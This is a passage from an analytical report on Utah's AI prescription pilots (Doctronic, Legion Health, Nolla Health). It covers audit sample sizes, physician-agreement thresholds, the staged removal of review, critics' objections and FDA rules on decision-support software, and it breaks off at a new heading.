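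Escalation rates are easy to collect because the software can log every case it escalates to a clinician. They are harder to interpret because some groups may need a clinician more often than others. If a system escalates Spanish speakers less often, they may be healthier, or the system may be missing their warning signs. Clinicians can find out which only by checking cases the system didn't escalate.

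### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the true error rate is 10% in one group and 15% in another. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula for the number of checked cases per group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. This gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 683 cases per group. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot plans to report results by subgroup, but the 1,250 patients in its first two review phases would fall slightly short of this even if they split evenly into two groups.

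Random checks require many more cases when one group is small. If a group makes up 5% of patients, clinicians would have to check about 13,700 randomly chosen cases to include 683 from that group. Sampling 683 cases separately from each of the two groups cuts the total to about 1,400.

Missed escalations take far more work to audit. Suppose the system fails to escalate 10% of the patients who need a clinician in one group and 15% in the other. To detect that difference, the audit needs 683 patients who need a clinician in each group. If only 2% of patients need one, that means following about 34,000 patients per group, including those the system handled without a clinician.

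Paired testing needs far fewer cases because each case serves as its own comparison. If changing the patient's race turns 6% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 220 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point drop in accuracy. Each pair has to use a different medical case, rather than a few cases being repeated with many patient descriptions.

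## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah: the Doctronic pilot

In January 2026, Doctronic, a US company that runs a health chatbot, began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. Its contract with the state will allow the AI to send renewals to pharmacies without a physician's prior approval, once physicians have checked its early decisions. The pilot doesn't seem to have reached that point. In reports up to October 2026, a physician was still approving every renewal, so the results so far are for AI decisions reviewed by a physician.

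The contract is a regulatory mitigation agreement, under which Utah temporarily declines to enforce certain licensing rules against a company testing an AI product. The state and the company signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. While the agreement lasts, the state won't penalize Doctronic for letting software authorize a renewal. It also won't penalize a clinician whose name is on the prescription but who never dealt with the patient. Patients who are harmed can still sue the company.

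### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman with diabetes has no refills left for metformin, one of the drugs on Doctronic's list. She creates a free account on the company's website, where Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain. An outside service verifies her identity. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If that fails, the process stops and she gets an email address for technical support.

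Next, the system looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions patients have filled. If she photographed an old bottle and her doctor has since changed the dose, the newer prescription should show up here, and the system escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

The AI then asks her why she takes metformin, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new symptoms or new illnesses. It also asks about allergies and recent blood tests, and checks her other medicines and supplements for interactions. Surescripts can confirm some of her medicines, but most of the other answers depend on what she knows and remembers to mention.

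If her answers fit the treatment guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they are complicated or contradictory, or suggest the drug is causing problems, it escalates the case. In the first phase, a physician reviews each recommended renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the prescription and can refer it back to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now*.

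The original list of medications the AI could renew had 192 entries, ranging from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Patients also have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, although the agreement doesn't specify how many.

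### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement reduces physician review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Press accounts often differ from the agreement. According to Mondaq, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and the company then moves directly to sampling about 10%. In a MedPage Today report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), a spokesperson for Utah's Department of Commerce also said the 250 applied to each class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives 250 patients, as the agreement does. The state can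 amend the plan in writing, so its spokesperson may have been describing a change, but the signed text is the better source.

Because the list has nine drug classes, counting by class would mean checking 2,250 renewals before the AI acted alone. The agreement counts patients instead, which gives an average of 1.3 patients for each of the 192 drugs on the list. Only five of those drugs are blood thinners, so if requests were spread evenly, phase one would include six or seven patients taking one. Even if the AI made no mistakes with seven such patients, its true error rate for patients on blood thinners could be as high as 35%.

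The agreement also sets no minimum score for any of the results Doctronic must report. The company must report how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. In later phases, it must also report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and how satisfied patients are. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's letter to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), requires "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, but doesn't define it. According to the letter, clinicians will review phase-two renewals "soon after" the AI issues them, but the agreement sets no deadline.

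None of the required measures directly shows whether patients were harmed. Doctronic has to report complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of, but these reports will miss many harms that develop slowly. The company also promises an annual review of clinical outcomes, but only in phase three, and the agreement lasts 12 months unless the state extends it.

### What the first five months showed

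In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

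For every 1,000 requests, those percentages give:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information or agrees with escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the first physician agreed on about 85% of requests (kappa about 0.61). But the AI escalated only 193 of the 258 requests that the physician wouldn't simply have renewed, a sensitivity of 75%. Without review, the other 65 would have gone straight to the pharmacy. The 91% agreement rate makes the AI look better than its sensitivity does because most requests were straightforward.

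The first physician may have been too cautious about some of those 65 renewals. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. In the other 3%, neither did, so the second physician shared the first one's concern in about a third of the disputed cases.

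The 97% figure uses a lenient rule, because a renewal needs only one physician's approval to count as appropriate. The second physician could turn a disagreement with the AI into an agreement, but doesn't seem to have checked the renewals that the first had approved. If second physicians had read every recommended renewal, they might also have questioned 9%, made up of the same 3% and another 6% that the first physicians had approved. The AI's score would then be 85% if both physicians had to approve, 91% if only the first physician's approval counted, and 97% if either physician's approval was enough.

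A second opinion is still useful for finding probable errors. Two physicians wanted more information in about 22 of the 720 renewals the AI recommended, so an evaluator should examine those cases first. If they were the only cases the AI should have escalated but didn't, and every escalation the first physician approved was necessary, the AI's sensitivity would be about 90%.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The slides give no figures for this, and a second review of only the disputed cases can't show how often physicians normally agree.

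The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if the pilot moves to the next phase, though that doesn't mean the physicians were lenient. They were checking a decision the AI had already made, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. They judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. Phase one covers 250 patients, some of whom renewed more than one drug, so a few hundred requests is a reasonable guess. With 250 requests, the 91% agreement rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%.

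The state welcomes the AI's overcaution and says it is in no rush to change this. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Reducing the 87 unnecessary escalations could help patients get their drugs sooner, but the AI may then also approve some of the 193 requests that the physician agreed should be escalated. The phase-one results wouldn't cover the retuned system.

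About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Physicians were approving every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of what would have happened without them. An outside security test found weaknesses under adversarial use.

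The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failing to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Even if those figures are right, the office still needs evidence that patients who use the pilot miss fewer doses, since some of them might have got the same renewal from their usual doctor a few days later.

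### The 99.2% figure

Much of the publicity about Doctronic cites a higher agreement rate. At launch, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The company's page for patients, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, gives the figure as 99.2%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the result helped convince the founders and Utah's Department of Commerce that the system could handle renewals.

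The figure comes from a study, co-written by both founders, of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, as a viral cough and mild bronchitis may both call for rest and fluids. But the diagnoses differed for about 95 patients and the plans for only four, so at least 91 patients had a different diagnosis and a matching plan, which suggests that the definition of a match was fairly generous.

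A high score in urgent care also wouldn't show that the AI can renew prescriptions safely. Urgent-care patients usually describe a new complaint, but someone renewing a blood pressure tablet may feel well despite a dangerous decline in kidney function that only a blood test would reveal. For renewals, the first physician wanted more information 9% of the time, whereas the treatment plans in the urgent-care study failed to match 0.8% of the time. These rates measure different things, but the renewal rate is the relevant one for this service.

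### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the program immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The signers argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. Without this review, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

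The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refused the next day. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. They also objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting, and invited the board to examine the pilot's data with them.

The reply addresses the immediate danger, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases. A physician's approval in phase one can't justify removing that approval in phase two. The board described how renewals ought to work, but in busy practices a covering clinician often approves a queue of refill requests after only a brief look at each patient's recent history. If patients would otherwise get that kind of review, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. Neither side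 had evidence comparing the AI with that kind of review.

The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a June 25 letter to the board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses clinically important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or treats some groups of patients worse. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until such evidence exists.

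This is the strongest objection to the plan, because the published data aren't enough to answer it. The college also cited the physicians' requests for more information as proof that their involvement matters, but that evidence is weaker because a second physician usually considered the renewal appropriate. The letter's warning about automation bias also applies to phase one.

Other critics worry about what happens after the pilot. TechTarget describes a JAMA Health Forum commentary in which Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", where a company substantially changes a tool after regulators have accepted it. Pavelle has said that Doctronic hopes to add drugs, possibly including injectable ones, once the system has proved safe. Mello is now on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, according to the state's slides.

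Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. In a May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) objected to the liability provisions in the company's terms of service. The terms stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Its later slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements.

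### Can anyone renew safely without the patient's record?

Most of the May memorandum is about health records. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, or a hospital discharge note telling the patient to stop a drug.

Suppose the woman who wants more metformin had a blood test at another clinic two months ago. It showed that her kidneys had worsened, which can make metformin dangerous, but she feels well and doesn't know the result. She truthfully tells the AI that she has had her blood test, and Surescripts shows nothing unusual. The AI recommends renewal, and a physician reading its summary has no obvious reason to object. Review before action wouldn't protect her unless the physician asked for the result.

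The office considered three policies:

- **Option A** would require either the patient's outside health record or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician before the AI could renew.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of these by the patient's second visit, and to record why a patient declined.
- **Option C** would change nothing.

The office recommended Option B, partly because other renewals often happen without a full record. Telehealth companies renew long-term drugs for patients they don't know, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. The office acknowledged that this comparison has limits, since an emergency physician can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. It also acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main use.

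Another reason was that a strict requirement could exclude people without a usable record, and the memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. However, Option A would let people without a usable record have a free appointment instead, so it would exclude only those who couldn't or wouldn't attend one. It would therefore reduce access less than one might expect from the 22.1% figure.

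The office's argument about safety is harder to accept. It reasoned that a full record would add little because the list already left out the drugs that depend most on recent test results. But the list includes metformin, statins and thyroid hormone, and the same memorandum explains how kidney, liver and thyroid tests can affect decisions about such drugs and proposes requiring new blood tests for some drugs on the list. The office also counted physician review in phase one as a safeguard, but the plan is to remove that review, and the reviewing physician may not have the full record either.

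The specific drug rules would probably protect patients more than a recommendation they can decline. The office proposed removing flecainide and adding these conditions:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel (which reduce clotting) | Questions about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, with any "yes" going to a physician; a first supply of only 30 days; up-to-date laboratory results; a physician visit at about day 90 and twice-yearly physician review after that |
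| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone (a blood pressure drug) | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 |

Under these rules, a patient on a blood thinner who reported no bleeding would still need current test results. Some "routine" renewals also need a lot of human involvement. For these drugs, the AI would mostly handle refills between physician visits.

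Option B could produce useful evidence if enough patients share their records. Evaluators could have physicians judge each renewal first from the AI's interview and Surescripts data, then again with the full record. The percentage of decisions that changed would show how much the missing record matters, at least among patients willing to share it.

### Where the pilot stands

The pilot agreement would eventually allow an AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor. The headline on a July article by Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026), presented this as already happening: "Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor". But in August, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. In October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, also reported that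 a doctor had to approve each recommended renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

The press is only partly responsible for the confusion. The Utah Department of Commerce referred to "autonomous AI" in its January news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic tells patients that a physician doesn't need to approve each renewal, which contradicts the state's account of phase one.

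It isn't clear why phase one has lasted so long. Pavelle says repeat use is "off the charts", but 250 patients is a small number for a company that told the state it serves tens of thousands of people a day. Fewer than 250 patients may have completed a renewal, the state may have kept full review beyond that number, or the state may be counting by drug class. Publishing the number of patients and cases would settle this.

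According to its slides, the state has strengthened its requirements on health records and removed one drug from the list, though HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) put the number of removed drugs at two in November. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more healthcare pilots that Utah has approved. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the wider effort.

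Doctronic's original 12 months ended on October 24, 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but the state doesn't appear to have announced whether it granted one. It also doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the independent review it started. The slides also list "third-party validation of reported data", which could mean only checking that Doctronic counted correctly. To support phase two, the review would need to include blind judgments from outside physicians and some follow-up of the patients.

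## Staged removal of review: psychiatric renewals and acne prescriptions

Utah's newer agreements, unlike its contract with Doctronic, set a minimum score that the AI must reach before physicians step back from reviewing its decisions. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, needs physicians to agree with more than 98% of its AI's early decisions on renewing psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams to new patients, needs 95% agreement.

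Neither pilot appears to have any published results. Nolla's began on October 5, 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* on December 2 that Legion still planned to launch by the end of the year, about eight months after the press announced its approval. But the thresholds are public, so we can already work out how much passing them would prove.

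### Legion: the same drug at the same dose

Legion's AI can renew a psychiatric drug only if someone has already prescribed it and the patient is stable on it. It can renew 15 drugs, including the antidepressants sertraline, fluoxetine and bupropion and the anxiety drug hydroxyzine, according to a report in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet (*A világ első állama, ahol Dr. Mesterséges Intelligencia pszichiátriai gyógyszert ír fel*, 2026). Patients don't qualify if their drug or dose has changed recently, or if they were in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. The AI can't start a patient on a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

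Patients have to opt in, and the service will cost about $19 a month. The chatbot asks about symptoms, side effects and suicidal thoughts. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must immediately escalate the case if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a human.

Cases that are escalated immediately may still not get an immediate response. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If that means office hours, a case could take three working days to reach the queue, then wait longer for someone to read it. A patient who reports suicidal thoughts on a Friday evening needs a faster route to a clinician.

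### Nolla: a first prescription

Nolla's app performs a harder task because no clinician has diagnosed the patient beforehand. The patient fills in a medical questionnaire and photographs their face from five angles. The software scores how severe the acne is, chooses from eight creams and gels, and writes the prescription. The options include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The state's "hard stops" require the app to refuse or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a known reason not to use the drug.

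Both companies reduce review in three stages:

| Stage | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | First 250 requests; more than 98% agreement needed to advance | First 100 patients, each prescription approved by two physicians; at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops needed to advance |
| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 requests; more than 99% agreement needed to advance | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly; same conditions |
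| Sampling review | A random sample every month | At least 10% every month, plus every reported adverse event |

Accounts of Nolla's stages vary. HealthDay (2026) reports 100 patients in the first stage and 400 in the second, while Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers about 500 (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires "hundreds of cases" before Nolla can leave the first stage (*Frequently Asked Questions*), which seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 patients.

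Utah approved two other companies alongside Nolla. August AI will renew stable adults' existing prescriptions for non-controlled drugs, much as Doctronic does. It will first check pharmacy records and screen for drug interactions and suicidality. Expect Fitness uses a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes for pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth, and drafts home exercise plans from those codes. Holland & Knight report that, at first, prescribers will review August AI's output and physical therapists will review Expect Fitness's. Both companies need the regulators' written approval to reduce that review. Neither appears to have published results.

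### What a pass would prove

To exceed 98% agreement in 250 cases, Legion can have at most four disagreements. Four would give a 95% confidence interval of about 96% to 99.6% for the true agreement rate. The second stage allows nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, and nine would give an interval of 98.3% to 99.6%. Nolla can have five disagreements in its first 100 cases, which would be compatible with a true rate from 89% to 98%.

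The chance of passing depends on the AI's true agreement rate, as follows (assuming independent cases):

| True agreement rate | Passes Legion's first stage | Passes Legion's second stage | Reaches 95% in Nolla's first 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | over 99% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | over 99% |
| 98% | 44% | under 1% | 98% |
| 97% | 13% | under 0.1% | 92% |
| 95% | 0.5% | practically 0 | 62% |
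| 91% | about 1 in a million | practically 0 | 10% |

Legion's thresholds are therefore demanding. An AI that physicians would agree with 97% of the time would probably fail the first stage and almost certainly fail the second. If the company could adjust its software and try again, an AI with the same agreement rate would have about a 34% chance of passing the first stage at least once in three separate attempts. The state's FAQ says that a missed benchmark stops a pilot from advancing, but not whether the company can start a new count.

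Nolla's threshold is much easier to meet, and is below the agreement rate the company already claims. Its internal tests found more than 96% agreement with doctors, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor* gives over 97%, with only "minor adjustments" to the rest. Fadul says Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. None of these reports explains who the doctors were or whether they had seen the AI's answer first, so the figures are hard to evaluate.

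A high agreement rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose only four of Legion's first 250 patients have a problem that should stop a renewal. An AI that approved every renewal would agree with the physician in 246 cases and pass, while missing all four problems. Legion's eligibility rules make such a result more likely because they exclude many difficult patients before the count begins.

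Nolla's ban on missed hard stops addresses this weakness, and Legion's pilot would benefit from a similar ban, which the state's summary of its agreement doesn't mention. But a record of no misses is weak evidence when few patients should trigger a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the app catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run. The reviewers also have to know that a hard stop applied. If a woman doesn't yet know she is pregnant, both physicians will approve the same cream as the app and count the case as an agreement.

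Seeing no serious reactions in the first 100 patients would rule out only a rate above 3%. If one patient in 200 had a reaction that needed medical care, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients, and still an 8% chance of seeing none in all 500 patients in the first two stages. Because physicians can stop a bad prescription in the first stage, the errors they correct are more informative than the absence of injuries.

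### Would a second physician pass?

An agreement threshold is easier to interpret if we know how often two physicians agree. That rate doesn't appear to have been published for renewing psychiatric drugs or prescribing acne creams. In the triage studies, nurses following an explicit guideline chose the reference answer about 94% of the time, and physicians without a guideline agreed with each other less often. Psychiatrists choosing a patient's next antidepressant agreed far less, but continuing a drug that works should be a simpler decision.

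Doctronic's pilot gives a rough upper limit on how often physicians agree about renewals. The first physician questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, and the second approved about two-thirds of those. They therefore disagreed on at least 6% of recommended renewals and agreed on at most 94%. If we took the first physician's decisions as correct, the second would have failed Legion's test.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to physicians, since Doctronic's list includes drugs that require blood tests, and two psychiatrists would probably agree more often about a stable patient on sertraline. But it does suggest that a pass would be hard to interpret. If Legion's reviewers agree with the AI 99% of the time, the cases may be very easy, or the reviewers may be deferring to an answer already on their screen. Legion could find out which by having another psychiatrist judge some of the same cases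 without seeing the AI's recommendation.

Nolla's first stage already uses two physicians for each case, so it could provide the missing figure for acne, which is how often physicians agree with each other. Both physicians are approving a prescription the AI has written, although the state describes them as independent. Their agreement would be more useful if each chose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

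Doctronic's AI would not have passed Legion's first stage. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals, TechTarget reported. The rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either of two physicians approved it, but even that would mean seven or eight disagreements in 250 cases, and Legion is allowed only four. Doctronic would meet Nolla's threshold at 97% but not at 91%, so whether it passed would depend on how the state counts a split between two physicians. Neither the state's FAQ nor its summary of the Legion agreement explains this.

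Utah has since changed Doctronic's terms so that each group of drugs moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. Previously, according to the state's FAQ, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The change probably explains why press reports gave different versions of the rule, and may be one reason the first phase has lasted so long. It should also provide much better evidence on the riskier drugs, but the changes described in the FAQ don't include a minimum agreement rate.

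### The case for starting with acne

The state's policy is to be more cautious about testing AI where a wrong answer could do more harm, or harm that is harder to undo. With acne cream, the likely harms are mild and reversible. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the drugs are available without a prescription. A patient whose skin becomes irritated can stop using the cream. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KPCW that acne is common and "comparatively low risk".

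Another advantage of acne is that patients notice if their face gets worse. Nolla's patients also have weekly check-ins, after which those who aren't improving go to a clinician. Someone whose kidneys are slowly failing on a blood pressure drug gets no such warning. A fairly low agreement threshold is defensible for acne treatment, because many of the disagreements will be about which of two mild creams to try first.

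Without the app, many patients would go untreated. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* cites Nolla's own figures: an average wait of 61 days for a dermatologist in Utah, 11 counties with no dermatologist, and only about one in ten people with acne ever seeing one. The app costs about $5 a month, though a compounded cream may cost another $50. A dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300.

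However, a patient wrongly diagnosed with acne may lose weeks before getting the right treatment, even though the cream itself is harmless. Success with acne would also provide little evidence for the products Nolla hopes to add. Fadul wants to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control, where a missed history of blood clots could be fatal.

Psychiatric renewals are a less obvious place to start removing review, because both a wrong renewal and a wrong refusal can hurt the patient. Someone who runs out of an antidepressant may relapse or have withdrawal symptoms. Magyar Nemzet reports that fees and administrative obstacles often lead patients to delay or skip renewals, so making renewals quicker and cheaper could help them.

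### What psychiatrists and pharmacists object to

Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, warned that automatic renewals could lead to an "epidemic of over-treatment", according to Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* (2026). People sometimes stay on an antidepressant for years after they could have stopped, and an easy renewal removes one occasion to ask whether they still need it. Legion's patients must still see a clinician after a set number of refills or a set time, which helps if the clinician raises the question. But busy clinicians also approve refills without asking, so it isn't clear that the AI would make over-treatment worse. The agreement rate can't show whether it would, because each renewal may look reasonable to a reviewer who considers it alone.

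Kious and John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Harvard Medical School, also worry that a chatbot will miss subtle cues or believe patients who misreport their symptoms. The drugs on Legion's list aren't controlled substances, so few patients would lie to get something they can abuse. They are more likely to lie for convenience, for example by denying suicidal thoughts because they suspect that admitting them will delay the refill. Patients can lie to a psychiatrist too, but a psychiatrist who knows them may notice that something is wrong. A physician who reads the chatbot's transcript probably won't, so this objection applies to Legion's first stage as much as to the later ones.

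The state justifies the pilot partly by citing up to 500,000 residents who lack adequate access to mental health care. In Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate*, Kious says the benefit may be overstated, because patients must already be stable and under care to qualify. He is right that the AI doesn't directly help people who have never seen a prescriber. It could still help patients who have since lost access to one, and free up appointments for new patients. Nobody has yet measured how many appointments it would free up, and the monthly reports the state requires from Legion don't appear to include this.

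Pharmacist Mohamed Jalloh raised a more practical objection in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). He said that psychiatric drugs may need adjusting after a sudden event in the patient's life, and that an AI is unlikely to accommodate this. Legion's AI isn't supposed to make adjustments, but it would need to recognize when a patient needs one. Bereavement, for example, isn't on the state's list of escalation triggers, so the chatbot would have to ask about it or notice its effects when asking about symptoms.

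David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, made two points about Doctronic that also apply to Legion. The patient's usual prescriber may never learn that an AI has renewed the drug. If a psychiatrist has prescribed a short supply so that the patient has to come back, the AI could renew the drug anyway without anyone noticing. Notifying the prescriber of each renewal would largely fix this.

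Nau also argues that pharmacists should have at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as an AI that has less information about the patient. Pharmacists can see which drugs they are dispensing and take the patient's blood pressure. This is a good argument for comparing AI renewal with pharmacist renewal, but it doesn't show that AI renewal is unsafe. A pharmacist also can't easily help someone who needs a renewal at midnight or is 80 miles from the nearest pharmacy.

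### What a 10% sample finds late

Once Nolla reaches its final stage, physicians may check as few as one prescription in ten. Suppose the app then writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, and one of them contains a dangerous error. Each faulty prescription would have a 10% chance of being checked, so there would be a 28% chance that physicians checked none of the 12 written in a year. Even when they do find one, the patient may have been using the drug for a month.

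Sampling is better at detecting frequent errors, but it can still be slow. Suppose a model update raises the disagreement rate from 1% to 3%. In a monthly sample of 100, physicians would expect three disagreements instead of one. If the company investigates whenever it sees four or more, it would have about a 35% chance of noticing the change in any given month. On average it would take almost three months to notice, by which time the app would have made about 85 questionable prescriptions instead of 28.

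Other harms don't show up in the sampled record. An antidepressant can trigger mania in someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, but if that happens three weeks after the renewal, the interview record will show a patient who was well. Nor will the record show that a woman became pregnant after getting her acne cream. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the reviewer is checking whether the decision was reasonable at the time. Someone has to contact patients later or look at hospital records to find these harms.

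The state has a faster safeguard than the monthly sample. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the app then goes back to full physician review. This could stop a dangerous product quickly if someone recognizes the event and connects it with the app. A rash on the face is easy to connect with a new cream, but a hospital treating a manic patient may not know that an AI renewed the antidepressant. Legion's pilot therefore needs active follow-up more than Nolla's does.

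To catch errors introduced by an update, physicians could simply go back to checking every prescription for the first month after each change to the model. In the example above, they would expect about 30 disagreements instead of 10, which would be hard to miss.

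## What regulators require and what they have waived

Utah has waived some of its own rules on licensing and telehealth prescribing for the companies in its pilots, but it can't waive federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Whether an LLM product is exempt from that regulation depends largely on whether its output goes through a clinician before reaching the patient.

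### The test for decision support

In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which a product must meet:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
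- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The agency recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation. The output should also flag missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its recommendations.

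One of the agency's examples is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It remains a device if it doesn't supply the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. An LLM that names a drug and adds a fluent rationale could remain a device for the same reason, since the rationale may not show what the answer was based on.

The condition concerns what the software allows clinicians to do, so a product can meet it even if clinicians rarely check anything. The FDA warns about automation bias and says some developers may need usability tests, but it doesn't ask them to measure how many errors reviewers catch. In Biro's simulation, physicians could question every drafted reply but missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones.

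### What changed in January 2026

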